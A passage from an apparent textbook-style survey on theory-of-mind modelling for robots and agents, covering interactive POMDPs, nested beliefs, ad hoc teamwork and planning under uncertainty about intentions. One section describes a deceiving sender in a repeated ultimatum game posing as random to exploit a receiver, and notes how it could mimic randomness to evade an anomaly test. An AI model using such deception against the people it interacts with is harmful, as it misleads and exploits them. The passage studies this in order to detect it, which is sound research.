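To notice that coffee and tea are both wrong, the observer has to check how well each explains Ana's behaviour in absolute terms. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes this for robots that learn a task from a person's demonstrations or from pushes on the robot's arm. The robot estimates how well the objectives it knows explain each input, and learns less from inputs they explain poorly. If someone pushes the arm away from a laptop, and the robot has no concept of keeping clear of laptops, it should be wary of concluding that the person wants it to move more slowly.

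The observer can get a similar effect in the kitchen simply by adding a hypothesis that Ana picks a cupboard at random. After the 100 mornings, this hypothesis would beat the coffee hypothesis by about 4 trillion to one. It takes very little computation and stops the observer from brewing unwanted coffee. But it treats everything the observer doesn't understand as noise, even though Ana's trips with the cups are perfectly orderly.

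Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, instead test a hypothesis without comparing it with any other. The observer simulates actions under the hypothesis and calculates what the real actions should score if it is true. One of their scores divides the predicted probability of each action by that of the most probable action, then averages the results. A coffee drinker should score about 0.91, while Ana scores 0.64. The test rejects the hypothesis if the real score would be very unusual among the simulated ones.

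The expected probabilities can change at every step, so counting actions is not enough. In 1,000 simulated interactions between agents that acted randomly, with probabilities that varied over time, the test was often right at nearly 100% of time steps. Using only a score based on overall counts, it nearly always missed false hypotheses, because the counts for any two such agents even out in the long run. Combining that score with either of the others fixed this, but sometimes required much more evidence. Fifty simulated sequences were enough, and each update took less than 10 milliseconds.

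The test needs a threshold, and a stricter one raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a wrong hypothesis. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy rejected a hypothesis when its *p*-value fell below 0.01. They suggest that an observer respond to persistent rejection by building a new hypothesis or falling back on a cautious default, such as the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The test does not indicate what the right hypothesis might be.

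The test can also miss errors in situations that never come up. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tried it in 78 simple games on agents that reacted to the observer's moves. It usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones. Some of these agents followed decision trees, in which each branch depends on what the observer did before. If the observer's play never led into a branch, the observer had no evidence about what the agent would do there. When the observer played at random, it reached more branches and caught many more errors, but it had to give up its own best moves.

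## Agents that model each other

Some of the agents in Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's games reacted to what the observer did. People also react to what they think an observer believes and intends. Suppose Ana and a household robot reach the kitchen doorway from opposite sides. Each would like to go first, but neither wants a collision. Ana will wait if she expects the robot to go, and that expectation depends on what she thinks the robot expects her to do. To predict her, the robot needs a nested belief, which is a belief about her beliefs, including her beliefs about the robot.

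### Types

Ana's preferences and beliefs together make up her type, in Harsanyi's sense. The robot doesn't know her type, but it can keep a probability for each one:

| Ana's type | Probability | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, expects the robot to go | 0.4 | Waits |
| Relaxed, expects the robot to wait | 0.3 | Goes |
| In a hurry | 0.3 | Goes |

If going first is worth 2 to the robot, a collision −10 and waiting 0, then going has an expected utility of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 10 = −5.2, so the robot should wait. The two relaxed types have the same preferences and differ only in what they believe about the robot, so a robot that tracked Ana's preferences but not her beliefs could not tell them apart.

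Game theorists usually then look for an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. If Ana is relaxed, the doorway has two obvious equilibria, one where the robot goes and Ana waits, and one where Ana goes and the robot waits. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) object that there may be no clear way to choose between equilibria. An equilibrium also does not specify what to do when the other agent departs from it. They propose instead that the observer use its beliefs about the other agent to predict that agent's action, then choose the best response.

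### Putting the other agent's mind into the state

An ordinary POMDP can represent another agent's actions only as noise in how the world changes. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP, the observer is also uncertain about the other agent. Each state is a pair (*s*, *m*), where *s* is the physical situation and *m* is a model of the other agent.

A subintentional model predicts actions without attributing beliefs or goals. The simplest gives every action the same probability, like the hypothesis that Ana picks a cupboard at random. An intentional model assumes that the other agent acts rationally on its beliefs and preferences. It is a type, written out in full:

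θ = ⟨*b*, *A*, Ω, *T*, *O*, *R*, *OC*⟩

Here *b* is the agent's current belief and *OC* is its rule for adding up rewards over time. The rest are the parts of its POMDP: actions *A*, observations Ω, transition probabilities *T*, observation probabilities *O* and rewards *R*. Everything except *b* makes up the agent's frame, which stays fixed while *b* changes with each observation. The belief *b* can include beliefs about the observer.

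We assume that neither agent can directly see or change the other's model, so Ana can influence what the robot believes only by doing something the robot can perceive.

After the observer acts and perceives something, it updates its distribution as follows:

1. For each model, it works out what the other agent would have done.
2. For each of those actions, combined with its own, it works out how the physical situation might have changed.
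3. For each resulting situation, it works out what the other agent might have perceived, and how that agent would have revised its beliefs.
4. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by the probability of its own observation, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

As a formula, leaving out the observer's own action, this is

*b*′(*s*′, *m*′) ∝ Σ *b*(*s*, *m*) × P(*a* | *m*) × *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × P(own observation | *s*′, *a*)

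The sum runs over the old states and models, the other agent's possible actions *a*, and the observations *o* that would turn model *m* into *m*′. The observer doesn't have to see the other agent's action, because it can infer the action from its effects.

### Two agents and a tiger

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The payoff is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. With one step left, it should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is.

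In the two-agent version, each agent collects its own rewards. If either opens a door, the tiger's position becomes random again and earlier growls no longer help locate it. Each agent may also hear a door creak if the other opens it. If both listen, each hears silence with probability 0.9.

Suppose the observer doesn't know where the tiger is and knows that the other agent doesn't either. For an agent this unsure, opening a door has an expected value of −45, so the observer predicts that the other agent will listen, which leaves the tiger where it is. The other agent will then hear a growl from the left or the right and assign a probability of 0.85 or 0.15, respectively, to the tiger being behind the left door.

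The observer listens too, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. The probability of this is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 if it is on the right.

| Tiger | Other agent's probability for "left" | Predicted | Probability of own observation | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.765 | 0.72 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.765 | 0.13 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.135 | 0.02 |
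| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.135 | 0.13 |

The observer now believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, as it would if it were alone. It also believes there is about a 75% chance that the other agent thinks the tiger is on the left, even though it hasn't seen that agent do anything, because both were probably listening to the same tiger.

If the observer hears another growl from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.97. There is then a 70% chance that the other agent has heard two growls from the left. If it has, it would be more than 90% sure that the tiger is there, so with one step remaining it would open the right-hand door.

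In one three-step game, an observer with an interactive POMDP starts with no idea what the other agent believes. After one growl and no creak, it predicts that the other agent will listen with probability 0.966. An observer that treated the other agent as noise could not make this prediction. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's comparison, such an observer always expects the other agent to listen with probability 0.8 and to open each door with probability 0.1.

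Better predictions raise the observer's expected reward in games of two or more steps. In two-step games, the whole gain comes from knowing how many steps the other agent has left. Tracking its beliefs starts to help in three-step games. The expected rewards are calculated under the observer's own model, so they show the benefit of modelling an agent that reasons as the model assumes.

### Why the nesting has to stop

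The other agent in this example has beliefs about the tiger but not about the observer. If it also modelled the observer, the observer would need beliefs about that model, and so on without end. Computers can only approximate infinitely nested beliefs. An agent that was optimal against every opponent would have to model each opponent's model of it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the impossibility of such an agent to the proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will stop (the halting problem).

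They therefore limit the nesting to a finite level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 agents. A level-2 agent can also model level-1 agents, and so on. In the tiger example, the observer is at level 1 and the other agent is at level 0.

Cutting off the recursion requires a strong assumption about the lowest level. A level-0 Ana would treat the movements of the robot in the doorway as noise, like those of a door swinging in the wind. Someone has to choose the probabilities of that noise, and a bad choice can cause errors at every higher level. If the robot is wrong about what a level-0 person would do, it will also be wrong about a level-1 person who is predicting one.

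The cut also guarantees that when two agents model each other, at least one has a misspecified model. An agent can model others only at levels below its own, so at most one of them can have the other's true type in its hypothesis space. Two level-1 agents, for example, would each take the other for level 0.

Each extra level also greatly increases the computation required. If the observer considers *M* models at each level, a level-*l* problem requires solving on the order of *M*ˡ POMDPs. With ten models per level, there are about 10 to solve at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Each can be very hard to solve, and no algorithm can solve all of them exactly if the interaction has no fixed end.

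Even writing down a deeply nested belief is difficult. In the tiger game, a level-0 belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. A level-1 belief needs a curve for each position of the tiger, showing how likely the other agent is to hold each possible level-0 belief. A level-2 belief is a distribution over such curves. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) points out that the curves could have any shape, so no fixed number of parameters can describe them all.

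### Particle filters inside particle filters

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz avoid part of this problem with an interactive particle filter. Each particle contains a physical state and a model of the other agent. If that agent also models others, another set of particles represents its belief.

To update a particle, the algorithm solves the other agent's decision problem, samples an action from the solution and then samples the new physical state. It makes one copy of the particle for each observation the other agent might have received, and in each copy it updates that agent's belief. At level 2 and above, it does this by running the same filter one level down. It then weights each copy by the probability of the other agent's observation times the probability of the observer's own observation, and resamples to restore the original number of particles.

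Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz compared the filter with a method that calculates probabilities at points on a regular grid. They used the tiger game and a problem in which a drone searches nine sectors for a target that may move to avoid it. The table shows the time for one belief update on computers with single processors of 1.7 to 3 GHz.

| Problem | Particles or grid points per level | Particle filter | Grid |
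|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, level 1 | 1,000 | 0.3 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Tiger, level 2 | 1,000 | 12 minutes | 77 minutes |
| Drone, level 1 | 1,000 | 5 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Drone, level 2 | 200 | 11 minutes | Could not run |

In the tiger game, the filter was over 250 times as fast as the grid at level 1 but only about 7 times as fast at level 2. The total number of particles still grows exponentially with the level, since every particle contains its own set of particles. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz suggest using fewer particles at deeper levels, because deeply nested beliefs are less likely to affect the best action.

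Planning ahead is a separate obstacle. Each step of the tiger game has 18 combinations of action and observation, so by the fifth step the observer could hold any of more than 100,000 beliefs. Planning four steps ahead at level 1 took 19 minutes. When the algorithm sampled only some of the possible observations, planning seven steps ahead took 12 minutes. Planning four steps ahead in the drone problem still took two hours.

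More recent work tries to avoid updating nested beliefs. *NestRL* (2026) trains a policy at each level against several fixed policies from the level below, and replaces the explicit nested belief with a learned summary of the interaction so far. This moves most of the computation into training, but the summary may be unreliable for a partner unlike those in training. For problems with many agents, where nesting would be infeasible, one paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) represents the whole group's beliefs as a single point moving through a low-dimensional space. It keeps only first-order beliefs, so it cannot explicitly represent what Ana thinks the robot thinks.

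### How deeply does the other agent reason?

An observer rarely knows the other agent's level. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework, a level-*l* observer can include models from every level below its own, so it can treat the other agent's level as another hidden variable.

Suppose Ana is hiding biscuits from her flatmate Ben in one of the two cupboards. The left one is nearer to her. At level 0, she ignores Ben and uses the nearer cupboard. At level 1, she expects him to look first in whichever cupboard is nearer to him, and uses the other one. At level 2, she expects him to predict that she will use the cupboard nearer to her, so she avoids it. At level 3, she expects him to see through the level-1 plan. Where she hides the biscuits then depends on which door Ben comes in by:

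| Ana's level | Left cupboard nearer to Ben | Right cupboard nearer to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left | Left |
| 1 | Right | Left |
| 2 | Right | Right |
| 3 | Left | Right |

Suppose the observer starts with equal probabilities for the four levels and expects Ana to follow her plan 90% of the time. If Ben is going to enter by the door nearer the left cupboard and Ana uses the right one, the probabilities of levels 1 and 2 each rise to 0.45. The observer cannot tell these two levels apart, however often Ana repeats that choice in the same situation. If Ben is going to use the other door next time and Ana uses the left cupboard, the probability of level 1 rises to 0.81.

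As with goals and biases, observing varied situations reveals more than observing the same one repeatedly. But this calculation assumes that Ana reasons to the same depth both times, and a level-4 Ana would act exactly like a level-0 Ana in both situations. An observer needs to tell those two apart if it wants to know how Ana would react to being watched, but not if it only wants to find the biscuits.

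### Behaviour meant to mislead

An agent that models the observer can also act to change what the observer believes. In the two-cupboard example, Ana's first step to the left raised the probability that she wanted coffee to 0.74, assuming she was not trying to mislead anyone. If there is a 20% chance that she is doing the opposite of what she otherwise would, the probability rises only to 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.64. If the chance is 50%, her step provides no evidence about what she wants. She could also exaggerate her movements to help a helper understand her. This matters in assistance games, where a machine serves a goal that only the person knows.

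*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) studies deception in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers the receiver a share of some money. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The receiver considers two kinds of sender, one that makes random offers and one that cares about its own share. Against the second kind, the receiver earns more by rejecting offers until the sender stops improving them.

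A sender that reasons one level deeper than the receiver can exploit this. It first acts so that the receiver mistakes it for a random sender, then makes much lower offers. The receiver thinks the sender is probably random throughout the game.

The deception works because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so no sequence of offers counts against the random-sender hypothesis more than any other. A similar "picks at random" hypothesis protected the observer in the cupboard example from overconfidence about Ana, but here it lets a deceiver pass as a random sender.

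The proposed remedy is anomaly detection, which checks whether behaviour is typical of the type that supposedly produced it. If offers were random, eight in a row would fall in the lower half of the range only 1 time in 256. Bayes' rule doesn't count this pattern against the random hypothesis, because a random sender is just as likely to produce that exact sequence as any other. A test based on the average offer would detect it, much as Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test detects a false hypothesis. A sender that knew about the test could imitate randomness more closely, but to do so it would have to make some generous offers.

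### Active inference

An agent in an interactive POMDP values information only if it leads to higher rewards within the period the agent plans for. In active inference, a framework from neuroscience, an agent also values information for its own sake. It chooses actions with low expected free energy, which falls when the agent expects to get the outcomes it prefers and when it expects to learn something.

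Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, use this to plan around another agent. Their planner keeps its own beliefs about the world separate from what it thinks the other agent believes. It builds a tree of possible futures in five steps:

1. It predicts which actions the other agent is likely to choose, given that agent's supposed beliefs and goals.
2. It updates its own beliefs to allow for each of those actions, then evaluates its own options.
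3. It considers what it might observe next.
4. It considers what the other agent might observe, and how that agent's beliefs would change.
5. It passes the values back up the tree and chooses an action.

Pruning unlikely branches keeps the tree manageable.

Pitliya and colleagues tested this on a 3 × 3 grid. In one task, two agents had to swap corners, and the shortest route for both ran through the centre. Without theory of mind, both went to the centre, collided and got permanently stuck. When one agent had theory of mind, it predicted the other's route and went around, although its preferences did not include avoiding collisions. In the other task, both agents knew of one apple. Without theory of mind, both went for it and one got nothing. With theory of mind, one agent searched elsewhere and found another apple.

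In the swapping task, the agents without theory of mind assumed that the other agent was equally likely to make any valid move, which is the level-0 assumption. The test therefore shows the benefit of one level of modelling, which an interactive POMDP also provides. It doesn't show that valuing information for its own sake helped, because the agents in both conditions valued it. Only one agent in each pair had theory of mind. If each had expected the other to go through the centre, both might have taken the longer route.

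### Models written as programs

An interactive POMDP uses the same machinery for every situation, even when a simpler model would do. Researchers can instead write a program that contains only the agents and levels of nesting that a situation needs. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents memo, a language designed for writing such programs. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* argues that such a language can itself serve as a formal theory of mind, with each program applying the theory to one situation.

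Its main example is Zoe, who wants to meet Ali at a bar but doesn't know which one he will choose. In memo, a "thinks" statement about Zoe contains a small model of Ali's choice. That model could contain its own model of Zoe, and so on to any depth. Ali prefers bars near his office, so if they meet, Zoe can infer where he probably works and use this to find him the next day.

Suppose Zoe thinks there is a 70% chance that Ali will be at one bar and a 30% chance that he will be at another. If she is right about those odds, her chance of meeting him is at most 70%. But a natural way of writing this in WebPPL, a more general language for probabilistic models than memo, gives almost 100%, because the program rewards every outcome in which the two are at the same bar and so changes Ali's choice as well as Zoe's. The equivalent mistake in memo is to let Zoe choose using Ali's actual location instead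 of her expectation of it, and memo won't run such a program. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework assumes that agents can't read or control each other's minds, while memo checks for these errors automatically.

The language can express an interactive POMDP, and it can also combine simpler models. For example, one program could model an observer who is trying to infer the beliefs of five agents, two of them competing and three cooperating.

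Programs in memo can also run in parallel on graphics chips. According to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*, this has made some models at least 3,000 times faster. The speedup greatly helps researchers who have to run a model many times to fit it to data, but the amount of computation still grows with depth. A 3,000-fold speedup makes room for three more levels in the same running time if each level multiplies the work by ten, but only one more if each multiplies it by 1,000. The programmer still has to decide where the nesting stops and how the agent at the bottom behaves.

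## Choosing an action when the other agent's mind is uncertain

A household robot's model of Ana is useful only if it helps the robot decide what to do. Once the robot has a probability for each of her possible mental states, it can apply the expected-utility rule from the umbrella example to her mind instead of the weather:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*m* | evidence) × *U*(*a*, *m*)

Here *a* is one of the robot's actions, the sum runs over Ana's possible mental states *m*, and *U*(*a*, *m*) is how good the action would be if Ana were in state *m*. The robot computes this sum for every available action and takes the action with the highest value.

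### Coffee, tea or both

Suppose Ana has just walked to the left cupboard, so the probability that she wants coffee is 0.74. The robot can hand her the coffee, hand her the tea, or put both tins on the counter. Handing over the right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one −20. Putting out both tins is worth 5 whichever drink she wants, because she still has to pick one.

| Action | If she wants coffee (0.74) | If she wants tea (0.26) | Expected utility |
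|---|---|---|---|
| Hand her the coffee | 10 | −20 | 2.2 |
| Hand her the tea | −20 | 10 | −12.2 |
| Put out both tins | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A robot that treated coffee as certain would expect 10 from handing it over but would get 2.2 on average, 2.8 less than from putting out both tins. Putting out both tins is a hedge. It is never the best action for someone who knows what Ana wants, so a robot that acts on a single guess will never choose it.

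If the probability of coffee is *p*, handing over the coffee is worth 30*p* − 20, which exceeds the 5 from putting out both tins only when *p* is above about 0.83. Handing over the tea is best only when *p* is below about 0.17. Between these thresholds, the robot should put out both tins, whether *p* is 0.74 or 0.6. An imprecise estimate of *p* can therefore change the robot's choice only near one of the thresholds.

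The best action depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. If the wrong drink were worth −2 instead of −20, handing over the coffee would be worth 6.9, and acting on the single guess would be the right choice.

The value of some actions depends on both Ana's goal and her belief. The robot could tell her that the tea is on the right, which helps only if she wants tea and thinks it is on the left. The joint table for the two cupboards gives this a probability of 0.18. If the remark is worth 10 when she needs it and −1 when she doesn't, its expected utility is 0.98, so the robot should speak. A robot that had stored only the separate probabilities, 0.26 for tea and 0.20 for a mix-up, would multiply them to get 0.05. It would value the remark at −0.43 and stay silent.

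### When the mean is enough

Planning with a whole distribution takes a lot of computation, so it helps to know when a single number does just as well. Suppose the unknown is a quantity θ, such as how much Ana values a minute of her time, and the utility of each action is linear in θ:

*U*(*a*, θ) = *c*(*a*) + *k*(*a*)θ

E[*U*(*a*, θ)] = *c*(*a*) + *k*(*a*)E[θ] = *U*(*a*, E[θ])

The second line shows that an action's expected utility equals its utility at the mean of θ. If the robot will learn nothing more before it finishes acting, it can treat the mean as the true value of θ and still choose the same action.

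The mean is often different from the most likely value. Suppose fetching the milk would save Ana two minutes, the robot's effort has a utility of −3, and a minute is worth 1 to Ana with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4. The mean value of a minute is 2.2, so fetching the milk is worth 2 × 2.2 − 3 = 1.4. A robot that used the most likely value would get 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 and leave the milk in the fridge. For a choice between two drinks, the mean contains the same information as the whole distribution. If coffee counts as 1 and tea as 0, the mean of 0.74 is the probability of coffee, and the probability of tea is the remaining 0.26.

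Acting on the mean can be a poor choice when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. Suppose Ana is equally likely to want no milk or 40 ml. Each missing millilitre adds 1 to the loss and each extra one adds 4, because she can add milk but can't take it out. Pouring the mean amount, 20 ml, gives an expected loss of 50, while pouring none gives 20.

A robot that ignores its uncertainty also overlooks hedges. Leaving the jug beside her cup might give a loss of 5 however much she takes, which is lower than the expected loss from pouring any fixed amount. But a robot that was sure she took 20 ml would have no reason to fetch the jug.

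Planning for the average also causes problems when the outcome depends on a threshold. Suppose the kettle takes four minutes and Ana is equally likely to leave in two minutes or eight. She has five minutes on average, so a robot that plans for the average will make her a drink, and half the time it will go cold because she has already left.

The derivation also depends on the assumption that the robot will learn nothing more. Boiling the water commits the robot to neither drink, and Ana may show which one she wants before the water boils. A robot that treats its estimate as certain expects to learn nothing more about what she wants, so it has no reason to favor an action that leaves both drinks possible.

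### Playing with unfamiliar teammates

The robot in the kitchen makes one choice, but a robot with a teammate has to choose repeatedly, and the teammate responds. Researchers use the term "ad hoc teamwork" for the problem of cooperating with strangers. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the main assumptions: the agents have not coordinated in advance, the learner has no control over its teammates, and the teammates behave cooperatively.

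Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, give the observer a list of types, each a complete account of how the teammate might behave. The observer updates their probabilities as it watches, then values its own action *a* as

*E*(*a*) = Σ P(θ | history) Σ P(*b* | history, θ) × *Q*(*a*, *b*)

Here θ is a type and *b* is an action the teammate might take. *Q*(*a*, *b*) is the immediate payoff plus the value of playing as well as possible after the two actions. This adds future value to the kitchen formula. Because a type predicts behaviour in every situation, the observer can plan for situations in which it has never seen the teammate. In larger problems, the method samples possible futures instead of evaluating them all.

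They tested the method in a foraging game on a 10 × 10 grid, where three players collect eight pieces of food. Each player and each piece of food has a level, and players can pick up a piece only if the levels of the players next to it add up to at least the food's level. The observer considered four simple types of teammate, such as "goes to the nearest food", all of which could see the whole grid. Its real teammates could see only part of the grid or were learning algorithms, and some changed their behaviour partway through, so none of the observer's hypotheses was true.

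The observer still earned more than twice as much per step as three algorithms that learned during play. With a posterior that gave recent actions more weight, it earned more than three times as much. It also finished 83% of the games, compared with 73% to 75% for the three algorithms. The observer often became confident that a teammate was a simple food-seeker when it was a learning algorithm, but this did little harm because the teammate had learned to behave much like one.

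The rival methods started with no information about how foragers behave, so their poor results show that good guesses about teammates are valuable, but not how much the observer gained by averaging over its guesses. The method also had plenty of room to improve, since six people who each played 1,000 games finished them all and did better than even a version that was given the teammates' true types.

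Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also tested the method at a public science exhibition in 2012, where 427 visitors played 20-round games against it and a rival algorithm. In rock-paper-scissors, it won 54% of the time, compared with 44% for the rival. The method estimated that visitors changed strategy every two or three rounds, and it detected these changes sooner than the rival did. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, over 28% of its games settled into mostly mutual cooperation, while none of the rival's did. The method's average payoff was no higher than the rival's in either game, so the clearest benefit in the prisoner's dilemma was to the visitors.

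### When the prior leaves a mark

As evidence accumulates, the prior usually has less effect on an observer's beliefs, but it can have a lasting effect on the observer's payoffs. Albrecht and colleagues compared ten ways of setting the prior in 78 simple two-player games. The observer always had the other player's true type among its ten hypotheses and often identified it within three to five rounds, yet the prior still affected its payoffs long afterwards. Different priors led to different opening moves, and the other player adapted to those moves, so later play also differed.

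Looking further ahead sometimes reduced this effect and sometimes increased it. A prior that favoured types the observer could do well against tended to raise its payoffs, even though those types were no more likely to be the true ones. In effect, the observer started optimistically and corrected itself if the other player turned out to be a different type. Calling a uniform prior "uninformative" can therefore be misleading, because it also leads to particular opening moves, and the other player will respond to them.

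### Right actions from wrong hypotheses

An observer can be wrong about the other agent and still act correctly, as in the foraging game. In a smaller example from Albrecht and colleagues, the other agent alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the observer has to match its move once. The observer considers two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each type predicts only about half of the agent's moves. But both predict "right" for the second move, so the observer matches the agent by then, whatever probabilities it gives the two types.

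Now suppose the observer's only hypothesis is the sequence right, left, right, left. The observer makes the opposite move every time and never completes the task, although it expects to succeed at every step. Albrecht and colleagues call a set of hypotheses critical if it can trap the observer in such a cycle. They suggest including a hypothesis that learns the other agent's behaviour from scratch. As that hypothesis improved, the posterior would shift towards it and the observer would escape the cycle.

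They also prove that wrong hypotheses are harmless under certain conditions. Suppose the observer cares only about finishing the task. If the set is not critical and the observer chooses only actions that an observer who knew the truth might also choose, it is as likely to finish as the one who knew the truth. A stronger condition guarantees that it is also as likely to finish by any given time. Software can check this stronger condition, but only if the user already knows the other agent's true types, so the check is more useful to a designer than to a robot in the middle of a task.

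An agent that infers another agent's type needs a list of possible types. *RecBayes* (2025) trains a neural network to recognise teams and tasks from the observer's own partial view, without seeing the teammates' actions directly. The method worked in problems with nearly a million states, but it chooses from teams and tasks it already knows.

An observer may also distrust its probabilities for the types. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train an agent against the least favourable distribution of partners instead of an assumed one. In their experiments, which included cooking tasks, this was more robust than the standard training methods they compared it with. A robot following this principle in Ana's kitchen would put out both tins, since that guarantees 5. Because it ignores the probabilities, it would do this even when it was nearly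 certain she wanted coffee, and so give up a better expected result.

### Dividing up the cooking

*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies simulated cooks who share a small kitchen and cannot talk. To make a salad, the cooks have to chop a tomato and a lettuce, put them on a plate and deliver it. They can split the jobs or work on one together. Sometimes a counter divides the kitchen and neither cook can reach everything, so they have to cooperate.

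In Bayesian Delegation, each cook keeps a probability for each way of allocating the jobs. With two cooks and two jobs, there are four allocations, including two in which both cooks do the same job. The prior rules out jobs that can't start yet and favours jobs that take less time. Each cook then updates the probabilities by inverse planning with the softmax rule.

To act, each cook picks the most probable allocation of jobs and treats it as certain. If the others have different jobs, the cook predicts their movements and plans around them. If they share its job, it imagines one planner controlling everybody and carries out its own part of the plan.

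The method therefore keeps a whole distribution but acts on a point estimate. This makes some sense here because each cook uses only the history that everyone can see, and not its own private intentions. As a result, the cooks should reach similar posteriors, pick the same allocation and make compatible plans. Mistakes also do little harm, because a cook that has misjudged the others can change course at the next step.

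The table shows the average number of steps to finish, over three recipes in three kitchens, with a limit of 100 steps. In the last column, each method worked in pairs with the other four.

| Method | Two cooks | Three cooks | With other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Same prior, no updating | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Updating from a uniform prior | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
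| Never shares a job | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Ignores what others are doing | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

With two cooks, updating saved only about two steps, which is within the margin of error, while the sensible prior saved 15. With three cooks, updating saved seven steps. It also helped when the cooks had to agree on one of several possible orders for the salad. Cooks that didn't update could get stuck, each holding an ingredient and waiting for the other to put theirs down.

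Bayesian Delegation also came closer than the alternatives to the judgements of 45 people who watched the cooks. But none of the alternatives averaged over the allocations, so the experiment can't show what acting on the whole distribution would have added.

### Single guesses at an intersection

Research on self-driving cars compares the two more directly, since a wrong guess can cause a crash. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot car at an intersection with another driver who may go straight or turn left. The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks whichever goal best explains the driver's movements so far. Before the driver starts to turn, both goals explain those movements about equally well, but the method still returns only one and can confidently return "straight".

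Jain and colleagues train a neural network to sample from a posterior over the driver's goal, using the car's recent path and, in one version, a camera image. They report that planning with this posterior was safer than planning with the single guess and no less efficient. The mean would work poorly here, because the average of the two goals is somewhere the driver is not going. The penalty for coming too close is also zero beyond a set distance and rises steeply within it, so it combines a threshold with a lopsided loss.

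Some of the improvement may come from the prior. Jain and colleagues' network learns from data which goals are common, while maximum likelihood in effect treats all goals as equally likely from the start. Comparing the network only with maximum likelihood can't separate the benefit of knowing what drivers usually do from the benefit of staying uncertain about a particular driver's goal. *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (2024), the earlier version of this work, found that single guesses did poorly when many goals explained the same behaviour. Prior knowledge and staying uncertain should both help most in those cases.

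A car can also be too cautious if it plans as though it will never learn more. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2023) describes a driver approaching a pedestrian who may step left or right. Planning only for the more likely direction is risky, but a driver who expects to stay uncertain throughout must make a single plan that works for both. The proposed method plans one initial path that suits both cases, followed by a separate path for each case from the time the pedestrian's intention should be clear.

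*Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) uses plans of this kind that maximise expected value over the possible intentions but must meet the constraints under each one. If avoiding a collision is a constraint, a car's plan cannot allow a crash under an unlikely intention to make the trip faster under a likely one. Maximising expected utility alone would allow this if the unlikely intention had a low enough probability.

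A car may learn the intentions of several other drivers at different times. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) lets the plan branch each time one driver's intention becomes clear. With this method, 94% of interactions succeeded, compared with 66% for a plan that branches only once. Both planners kept every hypothesis about the other drivers, so the whole improvement came from a better model of when the car would learn more.

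### A language model's assumptions as a decision tree

All these methods need someone to supply the hypotheses or the data to learn them from. A language model can suggest its own. Asked to plan a household task, it will mention in passing that the cupcake may be in the kitchen, or that its partner has probably checked the cabinet. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, noticed that models tend to use each of these assumptions to justify one action and never weigh them against one another. Their system, PCE, turns the assumptions into a decision tree in three stages:

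1. The planner, a language model, reasons about the available actions and proposes one.
2. The composer picks out the uncertain assumptions in that reasoning and arranges them as true-or-false branches, up to three deep. It can add assumptions of its own, and it puts an action at the end of each path.
3. The evaluator estimates how likely each path's assumptions are to be true, how much its action would then help, and how much the action would cost in travel or messages.

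The system then takes the action with the highest score, where

score = likelihood × gain − cost

This resembles expected utility, but the system doesn't add scores across paths, and it counts the gain as zero when an assumption is false. Suppose costs are equal and the only assumption is that Ana wants coffee. With utilities divided by ten, handing over the coffee scores 0.74 × 1 = 0.74. Putting out both tins scores 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.37 on the coffee path and 0.13 on the tea path. The robot would hand over the coffee. It would do so even if it added the two scores for putting out both tins, because they total only 0.5 and the −20 for the wrong drink never enters the calculation.

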